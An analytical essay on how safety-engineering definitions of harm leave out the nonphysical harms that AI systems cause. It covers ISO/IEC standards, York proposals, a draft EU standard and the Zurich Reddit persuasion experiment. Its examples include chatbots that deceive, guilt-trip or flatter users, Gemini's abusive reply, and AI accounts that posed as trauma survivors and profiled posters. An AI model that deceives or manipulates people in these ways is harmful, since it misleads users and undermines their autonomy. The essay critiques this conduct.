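# Harms from AI systems that engineering definitions of safety leave out

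## What safety engineers count as harm

Safety engineering aims to keep machines, vehicles and industrial plants from hurting people. Safety engineers define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, a definition that took shape well before chatbots. An artificial intelligence (AI) system can give a person false information, steer a purchase, or leave a student less able to reason unaided, all without injuring anyone or breaking anything. Regulators, courts and AI companies now have to decide whether such effects are harms and how much they matter. The engineering definition is a sensible baseline because, as *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) points out, much work on AI safety borrows its methods from safety engineering.

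### The definition in Guide 51

The core terms come from Guide 51, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish jointly for committees drafting safety standards. The current edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as "injury or damage to the health of people", and also counts damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society".

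With a gas boiler, for example, carbon monoxide is the hazard, a family asleep in a house with a blocked flue is in a hazardous situation, and poisoning is the harm. The risk depends on how often flues block while people are at home and on how badly the gas injures them. A boiler that poisons nobody in a million years of use still carries some risk, but engineers would call it safe.

The previous edition, *Safety aspects* (1999), defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". The newer definition uses "tolerable" instead of "acceptable", but ISO and IEC treat the two words as synonyms, and engineers still use the older phrase. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives risk as a function, risk = f(severity, likelihood), and describes how carmakers use the result to assign each item an integrity level from A to D, using more rigorous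 development methods for higher levels.

All of these terms depend on the word "harm". If an effect falls outside the definition, its source is not a hazard, its frequency is not a risk, and it cannot make a product unsafe however common it becomes. The first edition, *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), makes this easy to overlook. It describes evaluating risk as "an empirical scientific activity" and leaves social values to a separate step, judging whether a risk is acceptable. But somebody has to decide what counts as harm before the empirical work can begin, and that decision involves values too.

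### What happened to the word "physical"

In 1990, ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined harm as "physical injury and/or damage to health or property". The 1999 edition added the environment and kept "physical injury". The 2014 edition dropped "physical". Its foreword lists the replacement of "harmful event" by "hazardous event" among the main changes, but not the removal of "physical".

Medical device makers noticed the new wording because ISO 14971, the international standard for managing their risks, adopted it in 2019. Agarwal (2021), in *Avoiding ISO 14971 Mistakes*, tells manufacturers that harm now includes the loss of medical and personal information through a data breach. *What is new in ISO 14971:2019*, from a training company, adds stress and breaches of personal integrity. These are consultants' and trainers' readings of a deleted adjective, so they carry limited authority. The point about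 data has better support in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a white paper by Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips, who convened the working group responsible for the standard. It lists lost data and unauthorised access to data among possible damage to property or the environment.

Deleting "physical" probably matters less than it seems. Depression is damage to health under the 2014 wording, and it arguably was under the 1999 wording too, since a reader could take "physical" to modify only "injury". A false belief is not an illness, and it damages neither property nor the environment, so both wordings exclude it.

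The older wording, "physical injury", also survives in the 2013 entry for *harm* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. A second Electropedia entry from the same year extends protection to livestock.

The standards that engineers apply day to day build on Guide 51. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronics and software that perform safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown system in a chemical plant. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part that contains its definitions, cites the 1999 edition of the Guide as an indispensable reference. IEC's 2025 draft of the next edition cites the 2014 Guide and introduces terms for AI. Voting on the new edition of the standard's first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma (2026), an online catalogue of standards.

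ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, is narrower in two ways. It defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", which the online glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces, and omits property and the environment. It also covers only hazards caused by system malfunctions, as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) makes clear. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that create risk without failing, for example through a performance limit or foreseeable misuse, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains. This matters for AI because a chatbot that flatters its users may be working exactly as its developer built it. ISO 21448 widens the range of causes that engineers consider, but it does not change the definition of harm.

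### Why the definition suited reactors and aircraft

Structured risk analysis spread after the Second World War, and van Vroonhoven attributes this largely to the growth of aviation and aerospace and to concern about nuclear power plants. Engineers in these industries developed methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Such a method needs a clearly defined accident to work back from, such as a crash or a release of radiation. Fearnley and Habli add that nuclear plants were largely closed systems with well-specified boundaries, clear thresholds for failure and causal mechanisms that engineers understood.

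Injury and damage are also easy to observe and count. ISO (2020) defines a road vehicle accident as an unintended event, involving a moving vehicle, that leads to personal injury or property damage. Two observers will rarely disagree about whether one has happened. Reliable counts make numerical targets possible, and IEC 61508 has targets as strict as one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation. Severity can be checked in similar ways. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, advises manufacturers to grade it by features such as death, days in hospital and degree of disability. And hardly anyone disputes that burns and broken bones are bad for those who suffer them.

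Agarwal reports that, in practice, even medical experts apply severity labels such as "minor" and "critical" inconsistently, and that a word like "burn" can cover anything from a sore finger to a life-threatening injury. Safety engineers do count some psychological harm, when it resembles an injury. Fearnley and Habli include severe psychological injury, such as trauma, in the traditional scope of the field, and they argue that discussions of AI safety have since stretched the concept of safety much further. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, describes hazards as sources of physical, environmental or "increasingly some psychological harm".

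### Four effects that fall outside it

Nonphysical harm is any harm other than bodily injury or damage to things. It includes psychological harm, whose definitions range from passing distress to diagnosed illness. Four other effects, illustrated below, are harder to fit into the engineering definition.

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief by words or signs suited to produce it. Writers disagree about whether it requires an intention to deceive, which makes the term hard to apply to software, since software may not have intentions. A booking assistant deceives a customer when it reports that a hotel has two rooms left and the hotel has forty.

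Manipulation influences people by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. A companion chatbot can do this without stating anything false. For example, it might reproach a tired user every time they say goodbye, so that they stay for another hour out of guilt.

Epistemic degradation is a decline in what people know, or in their ability to find information, judge it and learn. A student who asks an AI system to summarise every reading may be worse at spotting weak arguments after a year, even if all the summaries were accurate.

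Autonomy is a person's ability to form their own values, make their own decisions, and act on them. Someone who asks an assistant how to answer each message from a partner, and sends the suggested text unchanged, may lose track of what they wanted from the relationship, even if they are well informed throughout.

Some of these people end up no worse off. The hotel customer, for example, may enjoy the room and never learn the truth. Philosophers would then ask whether the assistant harmed the customer or only wronged them.

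### How engineers record these effects

Engineers consider what people believe and how well they think as possible causes of an accident. Fearnley and Habli give the example of a pilot whose attention lapses and reactions slow because the cockpit display is crowded with information. A safety analyst records the overload because it could end in a crash. If the flight lands normally, the analyst does not count the pilot's hour of confusion as a harm.

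Guide 51 likewise treats users' knowledge as valuable because it prevents injuries. The 2014 edition ranks information for users third among the means of reducing risk, after safer design and protective guards. It counts people who cannot obtain safety information as vulnerable consumers because they face a greater risk of harm. An analyst who applied the Guide to a chatbot would therefore record a false statement about the safe dose of a painkiller, with poisoning as the harm, but would have no reason to record one about the fall of Rome.

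An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a risk assessment. An AI assistant has 10 million users. It gives some of them the wrong dose for a painkiller, and 1 user in 100,000 needs hospital treatment as a result. It also wrongly tells 1 user in 20 that they can withdraw money early from a fixed-term savings account without charge.

Its developer keeps a conventional risk register, a table with a row for each hazard. In a white paper, Van Vroonhoven describes the kind of record that medical device makers keep, in which a reader can trace every hazard through analysis, evaluation, control measures and remaining risk. The severity and probability levels below come from the sample risk chart in that paper.

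| | Wrong dose of a painkiller | Wrong statement about savings |
|---|---|---|
| Users affected | 100 | 500,000 |
| Harm | Poisoning | None under the definition |
| Severity | Critical | No entry |
| Probability | Remote | No entry |
| Control measure | Refer dosing questions to a pharmacist | No entry |
| Remaining risk | New estimate after the change | No entry |

The register would contain only the painkiller. The analyst would leave out the savings error when listing hazards, before anyone estimates probabilities or compares risks, so nobody would have to argue that 500,000 false beliefs are trivial.

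Some users misled by the savings error might withdraw money early and pay a bank charge, but this charge is a doubtful fit for "damage to property". ISO and IEC do not define "property" in Guide 51, and the examples that Fearnley and Habli give are infrastructure, critical resources and equipment. If 1 in 10 of the misled users paid a charge and the analyst counted it as damage, the register would include those 50,000 people but still leave out the other 450,000, who believed something false and lost nothing.

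Comparing the two problems requires deciding how much worse a poisoning is than a false belief about a savings account. With 100 poisonings and 500,000 false beliefs, the total harms are equal if one poisoning is 5,000 times as bad as one false belief. Someone who sets the ratio higher should worry more about the poisonings, and someone who sets it lower should worry more about the false beliefs. Both positions seem defensible. Leaving the savings error out of the register has the same effect as counting the false beliefs as harmless, which is much harder to defend.

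There is still a practical case for the narrow definition. One hazardous situation can lead to several harms, and one harm can arise from several situations. Agarwal warns that listing all the combinations can quickly become overwhelming. A broad definition makes this problem worse. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) defines harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties" and counts damage to reputation as one type. The phrase "other form of damage" could include the savings error and almost anything else a person might object to.

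The developer would have to answer three questions before giving the savings error its own row, and anyone who proposes a wider definition of harm faces the same questions. The first is whether the false belief itself counts as harm, or only the charge that some users later pay. The second is how severe the harm must be, since every adviser, human or artificial, sometimes misleads people about small things. The third is what evidence proves it. This harm is harder to document than a poisoning, which leaves a hospital record, because a user with a false belief about a savings account does not know there is anything to report.

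## Proposals to add psychological harm and rights to safety engineering

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) at the University of York argue that engineers should extend their definition of safety so that assessments of AI systems cover psychological harm as well as physical harm. They would leave out systemic harm, meaning harm to communities, institutions or society as a whole. The ten authors come from safety engineering, philosophy, law and several other fields, and they want engineers to adapt existing methods.

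The precedent for these proposals is social media. Regulators wrote the older online safety rules for static websites, and rethought them as evidence linked social media to depression, disordered eating and distress. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm as physical or psychological. It also makes it a crime to send, without a reasonable excuse, a message that the sender knows is false and intends to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm". This provision doesn't cover someone who lies to keep readers happy, and the York proposal has a similar gap.

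The authors describe three ways in which AI systems cause psychological harm: toxic content, manipulation and burnout. In one example of toxic content, a user asked Google's Gemini a true-or-false question about households headed by grandparents, and the chatbot replied that the user was a burden on society and should die. The authors also cite tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which three chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts. The tests did not measure how many people such answers hurt.

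The burnout example concerns Dora, a voice assistant that calls patients of Britain's National Health Service for clinical consultations. Other researchers, while building an ethics assurance case for Dora, predicted that if it handles all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the hard ones and may burn out sooner. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An ethics assurance case has the same form, but its conclusion is that the system is ethically acceptable.

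### Why the York group leaves out systemic harm

One of their reasons is practical. Engineers have to identify, analyse and evaluate a risk, and all three steps are hard for systemic harms, which develop slowly and indirectly and also depend on politics, culture and the economy. If trust in elections fell over ten years in a country where most people use chatbots, an engineer could not say how much the chatbots had contributed, or predict from tests how much next year's model would add to the decline.

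The other reason is that safety engineering would no longer have a clear scope. Fearnley and colleagues quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency taking on discrimination as well as injuries.

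The practical reason is persuasive for elections, but the authors also apply the label "systemic" to the spread of misinformation and the erosion of mental autonomy, which can affect one person as well as a whole society. A researcher can ask a single user what they believe about a savings account, or test whether a single student can still find the flaw in an argument. The difficulty of tracing effects through a whole society is no reason to ignore these individual cases.

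### Distress as the threshold

One proposal defines psychological harm as "emotional or mental suffering or distress", which covers frustration, sadness, anger and alienation as well as mental illness. It rejects a higher threshold, such as a diagnosis, because that could fail to reflect what users actually experience.

Under the proposal, the usual test of acceptable risk still applies, so software would not be unsafe merely because it frustrates people, as all software does. A chatbot that briefly annoys a million users causes psychological harm by the proposed definition, but it may still be safe.

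This seems right, but it postpones the hard decision of how many annoyed users are as bad as one user with depression. The paper points to better mental health data and to questionnaires that measure distress, which would help estimate how often harm occurs and how bad it is, but it does not propose an acceptable level of harm.

The reply also weakens their case against a broader definition. If judgments of acceptability can stop trivial distress from swamping an assessment, they can do the same for trivial false beliefs. They could answer that acceptability limits how many entries matter, but not how many kinds of expertise an engineer needs. Adding distress means working with psychologists, and adding injustice would mean working with political theorists as well. That is a fair objection to including injustice, but a weaker one to including lost skills, which psychologists and teachers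 already know how to test.

### A bow-tie diagram for toxic output

To show that existing methods can handle psychological harm, the authors use bow-tie analysis, a technique common in safety-critical industries. An analyst puts an unwanted event at the centre of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls, which aim to stop the event, go between the causes and the centre. Reactive controls, which limit the damage afterwards, go between the centre and the consequences. The authors' example, read from left to right, looks like this:

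| Causes | Preventive controls | Event | Reactive controls | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers monitor the system too little | More adversarial testing | A chatbot produces toxic output | Limits on how often users can interact with it | Major and minor psychological harm |

In adversarial testing, testers try to provoke the chatbot into toxic replies before its release. Fuller diagrams also include escalation factors, conditions that could make a control fail. For instance, testers who work only in English might miss toxic replies in Polish.

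The diagram makes it easier to see what each control can achieve. A limit on interactions helps when harm builds up through repeated exposure, which according to the paper is a particular danger for vulnerable people. It would not have protected the Gemini user, who received one terrible message.

But the example does not show that a low threshold is workable. A simple bow-tie diagram has no probabilities or severity scale, so developers cannot use it to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the proposal relies on that judgement to filter out trivial distress. The example is also a convenient one, because toxic output is an identifiable event that fits at the centre of the diagram. When a student's reasoning weakens over a year of reading accurate summaries, no single event is an obvious choice for the centre.

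### Harm to people who feel fine

A definition based on distress covers the four effects from the previous section unevenly. The deceived hotel customer who enjoys the room suffers no psychological harm. If the customer later learns about the other rooms and is upset, the same deception counts as harmful. This gives developers an incentive to make deceptions harder to discover, since doing so could lower the measured harm.

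Fearnley and colleagues treat manipulation as a source of psychological harm, so it counts only when it hurts the user. An analyst would record the distress of the tired user whose companion chatbot makes them feel guilty for leaving, but not the case of a user who stays just as long because the chatbot flatters them. Fearnley and colleagues describe some manipulation, such as paternalistic nudges, as relatively harmless. Their most serious example is a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death. Both York papers also cite the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, but they quote it from a 2021 draft.

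The student who loses a skill without noticing feels no distress either. The proposal is inconsistent here, because it defines psychological harm by suffering but lists "cognitive atrophy", which can be painless, among the psychological harms that assessors should look for. Adding loss of mental function to the definition would fix this, and I don't see how it would weaken the wider argument.

Someone who sends an assistant's suggested messages to a partner may be content, so the assessment would also omit that person. It would capture only part of the savings error from the previous section. Many of the 50,000 users who paid a charge would presumably be annoyed, so the risk register would list the error with a low severity. The register would still omit the other 450,000 users, who believed something false but felt fine.

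The York group distinguishes safe AI, which avoids unacceptable physical and psychological harm, from ethical AI, which also avoids social, moral, cultural, political and economic harm. An ethics assurance case could therefore cover the contented user. Porter, Habli and colleagues proposed a template for such cases in 2024, with respect for human autonomy as one of its main principles. The risk is that ethics cases get less attention than safety cases. Safety cases originated in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago, and regulators and industry standards support them in transport and energy. Ethics assurance cases are new and have no comparable backing.

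### Concept creep

Later in 2025, two of the York authors, Fearnley and Habli, took a more detached look at how the meaning of "safety" has changed. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how concepts related to harm expand over time. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. It crept vertically when people applied it to single or unintentional acts, and horizontally when they applied it to offices and the internet.

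Fearnley and Habli argue that discussions of AI have stretched the concept of safety in two directions. It has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse. It has also expanded vertically to include milder effects on mental and emotional wellbeing.

The earlier proposal to count distress as harm is mainly a vertical expansion, from trauma down to frustration. Including deception, lost knowledge and lost autonomy requires a horizontal expansion, because they are different in kind from suffering. People can be harmed in these ways without feeling any distress, and lowering the threshold for distress would not cover them.

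The two papers disagree about how far the traditional definition of safety already covers psychological harm. *Risk of What?* says that safety engineers have traditionally treated it as peripheral, whereas Fearnley and Habli count trauma as part of the traditional definition. They also include burnout, which the earlier paper presents as a harm that engineers need to add. If Fearnley and Habli are right, the proposal is less radical than it first appears, because it lowers an existing threshold.

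The evidence for milder harms also needs to be interpreted carefully. Fearnley and Habli cite a study by Qiu and colleagues in which language models played users who talked regularly to character-based chatbots. Mental state deteriorated in over 34.4% of these simulated users, which is weak evidence of how often real people deteriorate.

Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in considering more kinds of harm. Assessors are more likely to notice how risks interact and what trade-offs a design involves. Developers also have to state in their safety cases which harms they mean, how far they have reduced them, and for whom. They could leave this unstated when everyone took "harm" to mean injury.

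The drawbacks of expanding the concept of safety include disputes within the field, over both systemic injustice and existential risk, and a blurred boundary with AI ethics and governance. A vague concept also makes "safetywashing" easier, where a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Haslam's critics and followers also worry that stretching a concept pathologises ordinary experience and trivialises severe cases. This worry applies directly to a definition that puts frustration and suicidal depression under one heading. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall.

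### Counting any harm, or any loss

Some philosophers favor a much broader scope. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) hold that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Under this definition, the field includes bias, misinformation and loss of privacy as much as engineered pandemics.

They reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering because it would exclude work that everyone recognises as AI safety, such as theoretical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power. They also argue that adopting this view would make the field worse at reducing harm, because funders and governments would pass over good projects that didn't use engineering methods. They compare a research community that ranks all projects by expected harm reduction with one that ranks only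 engineering projects this way, and conclude that the first would prevent more harm.

That conclusion follows almost directly from assuming that funders already rank projects well, because a restriction can then only remove options. Real funders rank projects badly, and may do better in a narrower field where they can check results. Still, the argument shows that a method's limits are a poor guide to which harms matter.

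Harding and Kirk-Giannini disagree sharply with the York group about practice. They want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, whereas Fearnley and colleagues want to keep the two concepts apart, because merging them could obscure which benchmarks measure safety and hide trade-offs between safety and other goals. The two groups are partly answering different questions, since a research field can include any problem worth studying, but an engineer needs to know when to stop looking for problems and sign off a product.

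Harding and Kirk-Giannini also leave "harm" undefined, so their view does not settle whether the case of the contented hotel customer falls within safety. They accept that some ethical questions about AI are not about harm, including who holds power, whether that power is legitimate, and whether people are entitled to an explanation even when it would prevent no injury. If manipulation is wrong mainly because it is an illegitimate use of power, it could fall outside even their very broad conception of safety.

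Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that avoids a fixed list of harms. The analyst starts by asking stakeholders what losses they consider unacceptable. Typical answers include death and injury, as well as a failed mission, a damaged reputation and leaked information. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses, and maps who or what controls each part of the system. Next, the analyst looks for control actions that would be unsafe if taken, omitted, mistimed or continued for too long. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen.

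A school might name "students can no longer judge an argument" as a loss. The hazard would be that students receive finished analyses of texts they were meant to practise on. One unsafe control action would be an AI system supplying a summary when the teacher set the reading as an exercise. This might happen because the system has no information about why the student is asking, and the school could respond by giving it a list of such exercises. The analysis doesn't require anyone to feel distress, or a single event to put at the centre of a diagram.

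STPA's results depend too heavily on who names the losses. A hotel chain might list lost bookings and forget misled customers, who cannot complain about a deception they have not noticed. STPA also doesn't use probabilities. This makes it easier to apply to harms that are hard to count, but gives a developer no way to compare 100 poisonings with 500,000 false beliefs.

### Fundamental rights in a draft European standard

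European standards bodies have instead added rights to the definition of harm. Their draft standard prEN 18228, which iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces in part, is meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Its drafters started from Guide 51 and changed the definition to injury or damage to people's health, "or interference with fundamental rights". Under the draft, damage to property or the environment no longer counts as harm unless it can affect someone's health or rights.

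The drafters define interference as "impairment of the protection provided" and say it requires no detriment. If someone reads your personal information without your consent, they interfere with your right to privacy even if nothing else happens to you and you never find out, as with covert surveillance. This definition therefore counts as harms some acts that wrong a person without leaving them worse off. That is a much larger change than adding distress to the definition of harm, and it covers people who feel fine.

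Adding rights to safety engineering helps only where a relevant right exists. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity and freedom of thought, so a lawyer could argue that some manipulation interferes with one of them. But the Charter contains no obvious right to keep the ability to spot a weak argument. The drafters also note that some fundamental rights bind only states, while others create duties for private companies. A chatbot's developer could therefore dispute whether a given right binds the company.

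Rights are also hard to fit into a risk calculation. The draft keeps Guide 51's definition of risk and defines severity as a measure of a hazard's possible consequences. But an interference with a right may have no consequences beyond itself, so it is unclear what a company should measure. Absolute rights are even harder to fit in, because the drafters describe them as rights that cannot be limited under any circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with an acceptable probability of violating them.

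The draft leaves these judgments largely to companies. It requires providers of AI systems to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so two companies could assess the same chatbot against different criteria and both comply. The medical device standard ISO 14971 takes the same approach, which works tolerably well because manufacturers can compare injuries with those from existing treatments. A company assessing interference with freedom of thought has no similar record to compare it with.

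The standard is still a draft. Its authors finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The formal enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, began in May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. In Germany, public comments closed on 11 November 2026, according to the draft's page at DIN, the national standards institute (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

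Even if the standard is published, companies that follow it would be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, was cited there in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026.

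Critics of the new definition may have to wait for changes. To speed up publication, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible for the standard, decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

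## Deception without measurable injury in the Reddit persuasion experiment

Under the draft European standard, interference with a person's right counts as harm even if the person suffers no other loss. An experiment on Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion forums, is a good test of that idea. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts that posed as people on r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million users. The moderators who complained did not name anyone who had become ill or lost money because of the comments. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology, still condemned the experiment, and her words became the headline of an article in The Atlantic, *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025).

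### How the accounts worked

People on r/changemyview post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI accounts.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unpublished draft by researchers who have kept their names secret, describes how they randomly assigned each new post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies came from language models that received only the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. Community-aligned replies came from a model trained on comments with deltas. In all three groups, the software produced 16 candidate replies, a model chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers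 say one of them read every comment before it was posted.

In the prompt for guessing personal details, the researchers also told the model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though the users had done neither. 404 Media printed the prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

404 Media's earlier article, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, reported more than 1,700 comments, while Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed a public archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. One account posed as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the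 comments and found first-person identity claims in 43% of them. The label covers jobs and nationalities as well as trauma, so many of these claims were probably much less dramatic than those in the headlines.

Readers can take an invented identity as evidence. It doesn't matter who argues that paying physics teachers more than English teachers would breed resentment, because anyone can assess the argument itself. But a reader who accepts a point about abused women because the writer claims to work in a shelter is relying on invented experience.

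### What the deltas show

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They discarded the posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users' replies | 3% | 2–3% |

Losing more than half the posts could have biased these rates in either direction. The human rate averages everyone who replied, including people who wrote one hasty sentence, whereas the software posted only the best of 16 attempts. The researchers partly addressed this problem by comparing their accounts with individual users, and the personalised replies still did better than about 98% of the forum's experts. A delta also records only what someone said that day, on a forum meant for changing your mind, and does not show that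 they still held the new opinion a week later.

The profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, seems to have gained the researchers very little. Personalised replies did one percentage point better than generic ones, well within the margin of error.

If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 of the 478 posters said an AI comment had changed their mind. The other 400 or so kept their opinions, but the accounts misled those who read the replies just as much as they misled the 70. Anyone who says the experiment harmed people has to decide whether to count only the 70 or also the others who were misled.

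### The complaint and the university's response

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after finishing the experiment. In *META*, an announcement to users on 26 April, the CMV Mod Team (2025) said they would have refused permission if asked. They had already filed an ethics complaint with the university, asking it to advise against publication, review how the study was approved, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. They also alleged that the researchers had switched from values-based arguments, which the ethics commission had authorised, to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

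The commission replied that it had investigated, that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, and that it would review such studies more closely. It had no power to stop publication, and the university thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project gave important insights and "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". The university answered a complaint about deception by assessing the risk of injury, an approach close to the engineering definition of harm.

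The draft describes the study as approved, which overstates what happened. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as far as possible, and obey the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that this advice was not binding and that the researchers did not follow it. The university also distanced itself from the work, telling Swissinfo for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had started the study only after leaving in September 2024.

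Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

### Mill, Feinberg and the two parts of harm

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle protects people who merely offend others or damage only themselves. Like Guide 51, it relies heavily on the word "harm", which Mill did not define precisely.

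In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg argued that, for the purposes of Mill's principle, an act harms someone only if it both sets back their interests and wrongs them. An act wrongs someone when it violates their rights without justification or excuse. An act can meet one condition without the other. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery suffers a setback, but the rival has done nothing wrong. The philosopher James Woodward describes an airline that refuses to sell someone a ticket because of their race. The plane then crashes, so the airline has wronged this person but also, by luck, saved their life.

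Feinberg uses "interests" to mean the things in which a person has a stake. Welfare interests are the basics that almost any life needs, such as health, emotional stability, some money, a minimum of intellectual ability and a degree of freedom from interference. Ulterior interests are a person's larger aims, such as raising a family or writing a novel. A comment about dog breeds doesn't harm anyone's welfare interests, but it is less clear how false testimony affects someone who came to the forum to work out what they believe about abortion.

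Most critics of the experiment would agree that the researchers wronged the users. It is much harder to say whether the researchers also set back the users' interests, and three answers are defensible.

### Wronging people without harming them

In "Beyond the Harm Principle" (2006), Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, and leaves everything as it was, so you never find out. Ripstein argues that the trespass does you no harm in any ordinary sense, but that the state may still forbid it because you are entitled to decide who uses your home. On this view, the researchers resemble the stranger because they used people's time, replies and posting histories for their own purpose, even though they may have done them no measurable harm.

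Conversations differ from houses, so the comparison needs an account of what deceivers take from people. W. D. Ross thought that anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie. On r/changemyview this promise was close to explicit, since the rules against undisclosed AI told users what they could expect. Christine Korsgaard, following Immanuel Kant, argues that deception is wrong because it denies the victim a choice. People cannot agree to a deception while it is working on them, because they would have to know about it. Seana Shiffrin, in *Speech Matters* (2014), is more concerned with what lies do to testimony, which is the main way people learn what others have lived through. Her account fits an AI comment posing as a rape survivor better than one that simply makes a good argument.

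The posters had asked for persuasion, as the researchers stressed in their defence, and they had a point. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging when influence is unethical, distinguishes between hiding the intent to influence someone and hiding the means. Everyone on r/changemyview knows that replies are meant to change their mind, so the AI accounts hid very little about their intent to persuade, but they did hide the means: the software, the profile and the made-up life story. Users also didn't know that their reactions would become data, and they hadn't agreed to take part in a study by inviting strangers to argue with them.

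Extending Ripstein's reasoning from houses to lies faces a serious difficulty. Ripstein builds on Kant's philosophy of law, and in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) Kant held that telling someone an untruth does not in itself violate their rights, since it is up to them whether to believe it. Kant thought lying was immoral, but he did not think the law should deal with every lie. By his standard, a user who believed the shelter worker was real is responsible for that belief, and the lie did not in itself violate their rights.

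A defender of Ripstein can reply that users could choose whether to believe a comment but not whether to be research subjects, because they did not know about the experiment. This seems right, but it locates the wrong in the research rather than in the lie. Objecting to a company that ran the same accounts to sell dog food, and collected no data, would require a different argument, perhaps Ross's or Shiffrin's.

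### Harm that nobody notices

Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) describes a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and treat him politely to his face. He never finds out, so he never suffers, but Nagel thinks the betrayal is still a misfortune for him. Discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad, and Nagel finds it strange to say that it is bad only because of that unhappiness. Feinberg likewise accepted that someone can set back your interests without your knowledge, for instance by spreading lies about you among people whose respect you want.

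The users of r/changemyview were in a similar position for months. According to the draft, none of them raised the possibility that AI had produced the comments. If people have an interest in knowing whom they are confiding in, or in not serving as material for a stranger's project, then the researchers set back that interest when a user mistook an AI account for a person. The setback was also a wrong, so it meets both parts of Feinberg's definition, and the researchers harmed people who felt fine. By the same reasoning, the hotel customer who enjoys the room was also harmed.

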